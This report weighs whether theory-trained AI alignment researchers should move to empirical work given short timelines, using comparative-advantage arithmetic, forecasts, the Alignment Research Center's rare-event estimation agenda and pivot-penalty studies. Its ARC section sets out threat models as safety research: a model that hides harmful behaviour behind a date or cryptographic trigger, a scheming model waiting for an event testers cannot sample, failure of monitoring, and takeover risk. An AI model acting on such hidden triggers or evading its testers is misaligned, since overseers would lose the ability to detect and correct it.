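# Should theory-trained alignment researchers move to empirical work when AI timelines look short?

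## The question and the idea of comparative advantage

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems far more capable than today's. Some do theory, working with definitions and proofs, while others do empirical work, training and testing AI models. If AI that can do most research is only a few years away, the theorists and their funders have to decide whether the theorists should retrain for empirical work.

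Theoretical alignment work consists of definitions, proofs and concepts meant to apply to AI systems in general, including future ones. One example is logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner can work out every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real machine can do. The MIRI group imagined a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They constructed a procedure for setting the prices, which serve as probabilities, so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded sum. The result applies to a very wide class of reasoners, and the group didn't need an AI model to prove it.

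Empirical alignment work means experimenting on existing models by training, testing, monitoring and interpreting them. For example, in 2020 a team at OpenAI showed people pairs of summaries of the same text and recorded which one they preferred. The team trained one model to predict those preferences and a second to write summaries that the first would rate highly. Readers preferred the second model's summaries to the human-written ones in the original dataset.

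In this report, a theory-trained researcher is someone skilled in mathematics, theoretical computer science or conceptual analysis who has little experience of machine-learning experiments. The purest cases work in agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his working day as reading mathematics books, pacing about, and trying to state and prove theorems. He has never thought that his next step should be an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks current models do not display the phenomenon he studies.

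Forecasters differ by decades on how much time is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition is broader and covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

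### Two researchers

A natural answer to the retraining question, borrowed from economics, is that researchers should do the work in which they have a comparative advantage. This advice is sound but limited, and some arithmetic shows its limits.

Suppose researcher A can produce 10 units of theory or 8 units of experiments in a year, and researcher B can produce 2 units of theory or 6 of experiments. A has an absolute advantage in both because A produces more per year than B at either job. But for each unit of theory, A gives up 0.8 units of experiments (8 divided by 10), while B gives up 3 (6 divided by 2). A therefore has the comparative advantage in theory, because A gives up less of the other work for each unit produced. By the same reasoning, B has the comparative advantage in experiments, even though B is worse at them than A.

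Assigning the wrong person to experiments greatly reduces the pair's output. If A runs experiments all year and B does theory, the pair produces 8 units of experiments and 2 of theory. If B instead runs experiments all year and A helps for three months, the pair still produces 8 units of experiments, 6 from B and 2 from A, but A also produces 7.5 units of theory in the remaining nine months.

So if anyone does theory, it should be A. Whether anyone should depends on the value of theory relative to experiments, which the output figures don't measure. Suppose one unit of theory is worth v units of experiments. A year of A's time is then worth 10v in theory and 8 in experiments, so A should switch to experiments when v falls below 0.8. A year of B's time is worth 2v in theory and 6 in experiments, so B should do theory only when v exceeds 3.

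| v | A in theory | A in experiments | B in theory | B in experiments | Best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 6 | Both run experiments |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | A does theory, B runs experiments |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 6 | Both do theory |

A is comparatively better at theory in every row of the table, including the first, where A ought to leave it.

### What short timelines change

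Short timelines, the view that AI able to do most research or to take control from humans is probably a few years away, affect v, but A still gives up less than B by doing theory. (The figure of 8 assumes that A has already learned to run experiments. Time spent retraining lowers it at first, and AI systems that code and prove theorems may change all four figures.) A theorist who stays in theory on the advice to "follow your comparative advantage" is assuming that v is still above 0.8, which is the point in dispute.

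Shorter timelines don't necessarily lower v, because it is a ratio. Suppose a theoretical result is worth three experimental ones if both are ready and in use before the critical period, and that the theory has a 50% chance of being ready and the experiment a 90% chance. Then v is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.7, and A should stay. If shorter timelines cut those chances to 20% and 80%, v drops to 0.75 and A should go. But if they halve both chances, v stays the same. The case for switching therefore requires that shorter timelines reduce theory's chances by a larger proportion than those of experiments. That is plausible, since more people usually have to work on proofs and concepts before anyone can build with them, but it needs its own support.

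How far v should fall also depends on which forecast one believes. The November forecast relies most on a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares company records of real tasks with benchmark trends. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

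The long forecasts also have problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and experts had predicted too little, and company leaders slightly too much. The panel behind the 2050 figure answered before METR's report came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an AI Impacts survey of published AI researchers, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises, the 50% date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation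 of every occupation. The researchers gave those answers in December 2024, and the survey's organisers could not fully explain the gap.

The track record seems a good reason to discount 2050, and the redactions and Naam's data are reasons not to treat 2027 as settled. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the decisive events come later. A should therefore average v across the two cases. If v would be 0.2 with a transition in 2027 and 2 with a much later one, and experiments are worth the same in both cases, even odds give an average of 1.1. A would then take short timelines very seriously and still stay in theory. At three-to-one odds in favour of 2027, the average is 0.65, and A should leave.

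### How the dispute arose

For much of the 2010s the question hardly came up, because most of the field's work was theoretical. MIRI dates its focus on agent foundations from 2013, and it turned to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020. Even the institute most closely associated with theory had therefore tried a similar move before large language models became widely used products.

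The argument took roughly its present form in an online discussion in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at METR, held that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover was empirical, measured both by hours of labour and by the share of credit each kind of work would eventually deserve. Among researchers who agreed with her about the nature of the problem, she tended to be more excited by those running experiments. Her main exception was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, and she noted that its founder, Paul Christiano, is her husband.

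A critic in the thread replied that he thought five years of so-called empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside the work on making models transparent. He also argued that theory had established that there was a problem in the first place. Without it, Cotra and most of the people she hoped would run experiments would presumably not have been working on alignment.

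Cotra replied that she was talking about the next piece of work and the future, and had not meant to belittle past work. She noted that founders of large companies often end up with about a tenth of the shares. She thought theoretical arguments that identify the problem had been very valuable, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. She thought attempts to solve the problem by theory, such as logical induction, were worth much less. Her focus on future work is right for anyone deciding now, because v is the value of the next unit of theory, and a distinguished history does not itself raise it. That history is still some evidence about v, since if theory found problems that nobody would have found by experiment, it may do so again.

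Her opponent's complaint about experiments also matters, because v depends on its denominator too. Cotra conceded that there was less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it did not share her view of the problem and so worked on difficulties she considered less central. One test case was the summarisation work, which its critic was inclined to think had been bad for the world. The defence was that such papers, which rarely enlighten readers and are not meant to, build methods and practical know-how that laboratories will need once human feedback alone no longer catches a model's mistakes. If that defence fails, experiments are worth less than they seem and A's threshold is harder to reach.

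Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and previously the best-known advocate of agent foundations, had meanwhile concluded that too little time remained for that research to matter much. HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) quotes his estimate of the time left as "more like five years than 50", and MIRI closed its agent foundations team that year. In a statement reposted in a comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he also said that he no longer expected this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because, he argued, its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. This second argument lends little support to retraining, since it counts against experiments as much as proofs. Somebody who accepted it would do better to work on slowing AI down.

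David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, replied to the argument from time in 2023. Most of his points are claims about v. He argued that experimenters were often investigating problems that foundational research had identified years earlier, so theory makes experiments more valuable as well as competing with them. Timelines might also turn out long. Even if they were short, a complete technical solution would be urgent only if regulation and governance failed, and short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. Methods that work on the first human-level systems might hold for a decade or two and then fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would then want deeper theory. He granted that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to give the urgent work less than it needs.

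Manheim's remaining argument is about people and money. He allowed that mathematicians might do more good in deep learning if they were just as well suited to it, and that money should go first to experimental safety work if that work were badly short of funds. He denied both conditions but gave no data. The first denial amounts to a claim that theorists are like A, or a more extreme case, and would lose a lot by switching. That claim has to be tested against actual careers.

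Another objection to theory doesn't depend on timelines. In a long reply to Altair, a commenter from outside the field argued that a theory of agents that is never tested by experiment has no claim to describe real agents. Humans and current models are both available for testing, he said, and if a theory applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it on the first dangerous system. He added that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and people remember the exceptions. Another reader cited Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments as counterexamples, and said that most experiments don't lead to anything useful either. The commenter answered that those theories succeeded because scientists went on to check them. His answer holds up well for physics but less well for Turing, whose 1936 definition of computation probably owed nothing to experiment. A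 theorist who finds the objection convincing should have switched already.

### One researcher's choice and the field's

Much of this dispute conflates two decisions. A researcher decides what to do with the next few years, taking everyone else's plans as given, while a funder or the field as a whole decides how many people should do each kind of work. Cotra's claim was about the second decision. Even if the vast majority of the remaining work is empirical, a particular theorist could still be right to stay in theory.

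The two differ because v depends on how many people are already doing theory. Suppose there are twenty researchers, all with A's outputs. The first theorist's units are worth 2 experimental units each, and each additional theorist's units are worth 0.1 less than the one before. With all twenty doing theory, the last one's units are worth only 0.1, below the threshold of 0.8, so each researcher can correctly conclude that it would be a gain if he or she left. But if they all leave in the same month, nobody is left to produce the units that were worth 2. The best number of theorists in this example is twelve or thirteen, and no individual can find it by asking only whether theory is worth less than it used to be.

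Comparative advantage is useful here for deciding the order in which researchers should move. As v falls, those who give up the least theory for each experiment they gain should move first, and people like A should be among the last. How many should move also depends on v, and on how much the field wants to guard against being wrong about the date. A field can keep some people on work that will be useful only if the transition comes late while most prepare for an early one. A single researcher, with perhaps only a few years left before the choice stops mattering, has much less room to do both.

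## Kinds of work open to a theory-trained researcher

A real theorist has more options than Researchers A and B, who could choose only between theory and experiments. Several of these options use mathematical training but don't fit neatly into either category. The table lists six, roughly in order of their distance from what a theorist already knows. Distance matters because scientists' work tends to have less impact the further it is from their earlier topics.

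| Option | A typical task | What the theorist has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pure theory | Prove how long two programs must search for proofs before they cooperate | Very little |
| Theory about neural networks | Work out what a network will do from its weights | How networks compute and how training changes them |
| Defining and measuring | Turn "this system believes X" into a quantity that others can test | What experimenters can observe and control |
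| Pairing with an engineer | Design a method and its checks while a colleague builds it | How to specify an experiment and read its results |
| Full-time experiments | Train, test and monitor models | Engineering, experimental design and a new literature |
| Leaving technical work | Advise a government or run an organisation | Policy or management |

A theorist who concludes that pure theory is no longer worth the time still needs a reason to choose experiments over theory about neural networks. That kind of theory might be more valuable than pure theory for the same amount of work and still use most of the same skills.

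### Where mathematicians fit

In *Math for AI Safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) invites mathematicians new to AI safety to work on it. He divides building an AI system into five stages: defining the behaviour, measuring it, training the system, testing it and deploying it. His example is a tool that proves inequalities. Its makers define the desired output as either a formally checkable proof or the answer "unknown". They choose a measure, such as the share of benchmark statements the tool proves within a fixed time. Then they train it on worked proofs, test it on held-out inequalities and give it to mathematicians.

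When the tool fails in use, its makers go back to earlier stages. The tool may correctly prove a weaker statement than the user meant, which exposes a gap in the definition. It may score well only because the benchmark is full of short template problems. It may fail on zero denominators, which the training proofs rarely covered, or pass its test because the test problems share their forms with the training problems. Levine regards each repair as mathematics, from writing formal specifications to building adversarial tests.

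Levine says machine-learning researchers often concentrate on training and testing, and engineers on deployment, while defining and measuring depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others. For example, a company might want its recommendations to benefit users, but leave "benefit" undefined and count the minutes people spend on the platform. Posts that leave people angry or addicted would then score well. This makes it plausible that definitions matter for safety, but doesn't show that mathematicians would write better ones. Levine is also openly recruiting.

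One of his open problems is purely theoretical. Two computer programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each program can read the other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

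By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a standard system of arithmetic that proves "if P has a proof, then P" also proves P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The system can prove that if P had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making P true. So P has a proof, and the two FairBots cooperate.

That argument allows the programs to search without limit. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, analysed a FairBot that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length, and found that two copies of it cooperate once that limit is large enough. Levine wants to know how large the limit must be. Suppose a proof system S proves "if P has a proof in S, then P" in at most k symbols. What is the smallest function F for which S must then have a proof of P in at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where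 |P| is the length of P? If F grows at most polynomially and somebody finds the constants, a designer could work out how much computing two such programs need to cooperate.

This problem doesn't involve neural networks, and no experiment on one could settle it. But Levine suggests starting with a small computation that runs the bounded search for two simple agents in a weak proof system and tabulates the smallest k at which they cooperate.

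Levine also poses a problem about what training finds. Researchers have trained small networks on the multiplication tables of finite groups, which are sets whose elements combine by a fixed rule, as hours do on a clock face. The networks compute products by using some of the group's irreducible representations, its most basic descriptions in terms of matrices. Which ones a network uses depends on its random starting weights. Levine fixes the group, a network with one hidden layer of a given width, Gaussian starting weights and an idealised, continuous form of training that penalises large weights. He then asks which representations the network learns, with what probability, and how this depends on the width and the strength of the penalty.

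Experimenters have already published tables of the representations that such networks learned, and any proposed theorem would have to account for them. The problem also bears more directly on safety, because several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, and the one that training finds determines how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. An algebraist could start on it without running any experiments, but would have to learn how networks train, and could be wrong about the networks.

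Theory about neural networks can also rest on assumptions that don't hold for real ones. Singular learning theory, which Levine presents at length, helps to explain why a model with a vast number of parameters can still predict well on new data. The textbook penalty for complexity in a model with d parameters and n observations is (d/2) log n, which is log n for two parameters. This assumes a single best setting of the parameters. If the two parameters are a and b and the loss is a²b², the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The region where the loss is below a small ε then has an area of order √ε × log(1/ε), much larger than the area of order ε around an isolated best point, and the main term of the penalty falls to ½ log n. Many settings of a network's parameters also compute the same function, so counting parameters overstates its complexity. But the general theorem concerns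 Bayesian prediction, which averages over all settings of the parameters, while real training follows a single path to a single setting. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts where that path ends.

### The Alignment Research Center: why sampling is not enough

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical work on neural networks that aims to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to observe.

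Developers normally estimate a failure rate by running the model on many inputs and counting the failures. If the model fails once in ten billion runs and they run it a billion times, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. Jacob Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that such small rates matter mainly because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and realize it was being tested. A trigger could even depend on a cryptographic function, which would leave testers no practical way to find an input that sets it off.

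Someone who could examine the model's internal workings might find the branch that checks the date. A good method for estimating low probabilities would also help the testers, because they would no longer need a single article that passes as one from 2032. They could generate a collection of articles, randomising the president's name and every other detail they were unsure of so that a tiny fraction passed the date check, and then estimate the probability of failure over the whole collection.

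Mechanistic estimation, ARC's approach, means deducing a network's average output from its weights. For example, a very small network might have two inputs, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One hidden neuron computes 3 times the first input plus 4 times the second, and the other computes 6 times the first input minus 8 times the second. Each neuron outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is 3 times the first neuron's output, minus the second's.

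The sums in the two neurons follow bell curves with standard deviations of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and √(6² + 8²) = 10. Replacing the negative half of each curve with zeros gives an average output of the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is about 1.995 for the first neuron and 3.99 for the second. The network's average output is therefore 3 × 1.995 − 3.99, or about 2. This calculation requires no runs of the network, while sampling would need about 13,000 to get a typical error of 0.1, because single outputs have a standard deviation of about 11.4.

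The gain is greater for rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this directly, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately and multiply them.

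Real networks rarely have such a convenient structure, but ARC conjectures that they always have enough structure for an estimator to be at least as accurate as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there would be an estimator that works for any weights, given a suitable explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the weights. In roughly the computing time of N runs, its squared error would be no larger than that of averaging N random runs, which is the variance of the output divided by N. An explanation could satisfy this by simply containing the answer, so ARC splits the input into two parts, fixes one at random and asks for the average over the other. The same short explanation then has to work whatever value is fixed.

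The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but its working rule is that the estimator can't infer that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already observed. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 n-bit inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without a further explanation, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero when n is large, because no known feature of the network's structure justifies extending the pattern to other inputs. ARC thinks that if the output really is always 1, there is a short explanation for it that would correct the estimate.

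The argument for the conjecture is that large discrepancies have causes. If a circuit is expected to output 1 in 50% of runs but does so in 49%, sampling will detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. Unless the difference is due to chance, something in the circuit must produce it, and an explanation can identify it. If the difference is due to chance, for example because only ten input bits matter and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations happen not to split evenly, the estimator can use its computing time to check those combinations directly.

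These explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, since people don't need to read them. But somebody has to find them. In a stronger version of the conjecture, every training procedure therefore has a matching procedure that runs alongside it and finds the explanation in comparable time. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a reason to study a network during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were disguised this way, nobody could analyse them afterwards, but somebody who had recorded the structure as it formed might still understand the network. ARC would then use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model until the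 estimate was acceptably small.

### What ARC has achieved

The bell-curve calculation stops being exact after one layer, because the neurons' outputs are lopsided and correlated. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carry more information from layer to layer by tracking cumulants. These statistics begin with means, variances and covariances and continue with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network, with random weights and random Gaussian inputs.

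The group proves that, for such networks with a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, its best method reaches a small enough target error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with width. In experiments at width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

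The method's performance on rare events is closer to what ARC needs. The group gave it about as much computing as running a network with four hidden layers 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The method's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and some minor steps take up most of the running time in the group's current code.

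Trained networks are much harder. Hilton describes earlier experiments in which he and colleagues studied language models of one to four layers with roughly a million parameters. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that a model ranked a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose words for which the chance of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method of estimating it the computing time of about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs likely to produce the event and then corrects for doing so. Hilton noted that the method based on internals used only the last hidden layer, and that ARC hopes to use the earlier layers.

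By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reported substantial progress, but no solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights was trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest open to outsiders, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that uses networks with random weights. AIcrowd, the contest's co-organiser, says methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal "and remarkably hard".

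Other parts of the plan have barely begun. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, and he thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align a model to. ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good-looking result for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't say how that would work and doubts that any colleague can. He admits that ARC does not fully understand how to turn a network's structure into usable explanations in even one non-trivial case, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

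### The case against the agenda and the case for it

A postdoctoral mathematical physicist who was moving into AI safety in 2026 asked whether the agenda contained tractable mathematics and whether that mathematics would matter if the programme succeeded. The physicist judged the mathematics tractable, since the estimation problems are well posed and open and the cumulant results are solid. But the physicist found no concrete proposal for the parts that would deliver safety, and advised anyone who wants a solution within a few years to look elsewhere. The physicist disclosed having been rejected in the second round of applications to a training programme's ARC track, but said most of these conclusions came before the rejection. Winer's own list of gaps supports much of the assessment.

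Winer accepts ordinary sampling for learning what inputs a model will meet, since nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. The physicist's most original objection is that a growing share of those inputs comes from other models, as retrieved web pages, pasted answers and messages between AI agents. Sampling would still describe such inputs correctly but would no longer reveal what people want, so the objection applies mainly to the choice of what to align a model to. The physicist also regards the estimators as an advance in AI capabilities, because they can help to train networks. This benefit has not yet appeared in practice. When Wu and colleagues trained one small network to imitate another, their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

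David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose posts on the agenda's obstacles ARC features on its site, is more sceptical. According to the physicist, Matolcsi puts the chance that the whole plan succeeds close to zero. One of his objections is that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so researchers could waste effort searching for one. Another is that a scheming model could wait for an event that testers can neither produce nor expect to sample, such as the factorisation of a particular enormous number. People at ARC accept that these obstacles are real and dispute only whether they are insoluble.

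Christiano had experience of applied work when he came back to run ARC, having co-written the OpenAI summarisation study. In *Returning to ARC*, published in the second half of 2026, he announces that he is its executive director again and that the research agenda will be his main focus for the next six months. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

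Christiano worries that the existing methods would fail together. Most current research, he argues, tries to shape what models learn in training, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect misalignment. If capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, adjusting the training could fail. If people can no longer recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out, monitoring fails too. Researchers who detected misalignment would then not know how to fix it. A slowdown might add months or years, but Christiano expects that period to be chaotic and short of human attention, and he thinks AI systems may still be poor at conceptual research. He therefore wants some of the thinking done in advance, and he believes this is possible because he thinks his 2016 sketch of how powerful AI might work still describes the systems of 2026 well.

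ARC's plan depends on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the phenomenon was. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

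A 2% relative cut in such a risk would be a great deal for one small organisation, but the estimate depends heavily on how much the work raises the chance of success. If success would halve the risk, and ARC's work in these years raises the chance of success by four percentage points, the expected cut is 2%. If Matolcsi is nearer the truth and the work raises the chance by only 0.2 points, the cut is 0.1%, and many experimental projects would compete with it. No published result settles which estimate is closer, and Christiano is judging an organisation he founded.

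He acknowledges one of the main arguments against his choice. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but people might still lose control by applying them badly. Anyone who could help apply them well would do more good that way. He also thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of AI systems, with only a little into fundamentally new methods. His decision therefore supports a particular theoretical project, as insurance against a failure that most other projects share, and only weakly supports staying in theory in general.

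Christiano's case for theory differs from most in its timescale. Manheim's case for foundational work rested partly on the possibility that timelines turn out long. Christiano's work has to succeed before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he sees a significant probability that, if it is going to fail, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. A theorist who joins ARC can therefore plan to reconsider within a year, which few programmes in pure theory allow.

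Joining the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also requires less retraining than moving to experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a favourable account by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, who spent two weeks there on small projects suited to that background. The visitor found that ARC ran much like a university computer science laboratory, where a day's work meant arguing at a whiteboard over a combinatorics problem. ARC particularly wants computer scientists, mathematicians and theoretical physicists. It usually takes people on for ten weeks before offering a permanent post, which is a fairly short time to spend finding out whether the work suits them.

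### Measurement, engineering and work outside research

Other theorists may do more by giving experimenters something to measure. Levine recounts a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on how an agent's behaviour can reveal its beliefs about the world. For example, an agent might choose between two treatments and score a point for each cure. A hidden condition determines which treatment can work. The experimenter sets the condition to favour the first treatment with probability α, tells the agent α, and watches its choices as α varies. If the agent switches from the second treatment to the first when α reaches 0.4, it must expect the same number of cures from both at that point. This means 0.4 times its estimate of the first treatment's effectiveness equals 0.6 times its estimate of the second's. The agent therefore believes that the first treatment is 1.5 times as effective as the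 second when each is able to work.

Richens and Everitt show that, by repeating this trick, an experimenter can almost always recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's score, if the agent chooses nearly optimally under every such intervention. They assume that the experimenter knows what the agent is trying to achieve and can ask it unlimited questions with exact answers, and that the agent's choices have no later effects on the world. Levine's open problem is how many experiments the method would take if each one showed only a single choice. Solving it is still work for a probabilist, but experimenters could use the answer to decide how much data to collect. It is also useful for them to know in advance that they can't recover an agent's goals and beliefs together from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

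A theorist can get closer to running systems by pairing with an engineer. In ARC's work on random networks, for example, Wu and colleagues found through error analysis that the plainest version of their method would not become more accurate as networks grew wider, which led them to two corrections. When they ran the method without the corrections, its error stopped shrinking with width, as they had predicted. Without this analysis, an engineer could have spent a long time adjusting the plain version. Running the method also showed how it performed at realistic widths, which a theorist working alone would not have known.

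In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano advertises for an engineer to build tools that automate as much of the ARC researchers' work as possible. Working with an engineer in this way saves a theorist much of the retraining time that full-time experimental work would require. But the engineer could have been running somebody else's experiments, so a fair comparison is between what the two produce together and what each would have produced otherwise.

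A theorist who turns to full-time experiments would join the research on training, monitoring and detection that Christiano thinks many people should do. This work is urgent, and it addresses the cases in which existing methods can succeed if people apply them well enough, but it makes the least use of what the theorist already knows. Mathematical training may still help. Importance sampling, which performed best in Hilton's comparison, depends on choosing a good distribution and correcting for it exactly. But someone also had to build the models, write the code and pay for a billion runs to find the true probabilities, and a newcomer would have to learn to do most of that.

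The option furthest from theory is to leave technical work. Christiano still spends one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, so advising need not be full-time. ARC is also looking for a chief of staff to manage hiring, funding and communication, which would otherwise take up Christiano's research time. Levine writes that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman systems. He notes that a bill to ban superintelligence is before the House of Commons and another is on its way in Congress. A theorist who doubts that either proofs or experiments will be ready in time could work on such laws. This work would use little of their mathematical training beyond the ability to tell whether a developer's safety claim follows from the evidence.

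## What studies of scientists show about changing fields

Most of the evidence that the distance of a move matters comes from one study, *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They calculated how far each of 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 was from its authors' earlier work. A pivot is a move to topics or methods far from that earlier work, and the pivot penalty is the fall in a paper's impact as the distance grows.

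Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers move by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in their earlier papers. Suppose a theorist's earlier papers cite a logic journal 24 times and a machine-learning journal 7 times, and a new paper cites them 3 and 4 times. If each pair of counts is drawn as an arrow on a graph, the cosine of the angle between the arrows is (24 × 3 + 7 × 4) ÷ (25 × 5), or 0.8, where 25 and 5 are the arrows' lengths. The pivot is one minus the cosine, or 0.2. If the new paper cites only the machine-learning journal, the cosine is 7 ÷ 25, or 0.28, and the pivot is 0.72. If the theorist had never cited that journal before, the pivot would be 1, the maximum.

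This score reflects what researchers read more than what they can do. Someone who applies familiar probability theory to neural networks, as the Alignment Research Center's staff do, might start citing a whole new literature and get a high pivot score while using much the same mathematics.

Papers close to their authors' earlier work were the most likely to be highly cited. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields*, 7.4% of the papers that pivoted least from earlier work reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year, against 2.2% of those that pivoted most. Some of this gap could arise because stronger researchers pivot less, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with their other papers. In that comparison, low-pivot work was 2.1% more likely to reach the top 5%, and high-pivot work was 1.8% less likely. If these are percentage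 points, as they appear to be, the gap shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.9. A researcher with an average chance of 5% would then have about a 7.1% chance with work close to their earlier research and 3.2% with the most distant work, a fall of about 55%.

Work far from a scientist's earlier research was also published less often, so citation counts leave out more of its failures. Preprints, which authors post before peer review, were later published about 35% less often when they involved large pivots.

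### Moves that events forced

Comparing each researcher's papers with their own other work doesn't account for why they moved when they did. Researchers may change direction because they have run out of ideas, in which case their next papers might have been just as weak if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that made researchers move.

A retraction can push researchers away from a topic, because those who were building on the retracted paper lose part of the basis for their work. Hill and colleagues found that these researchers pivoted more than comparable researchers unaffected by a retraction, and that the impact of their work fell.

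COVID-19 led scientists from other fields to study the disease. The team compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but the advantage shrank the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, and a large move cancelled most of it.

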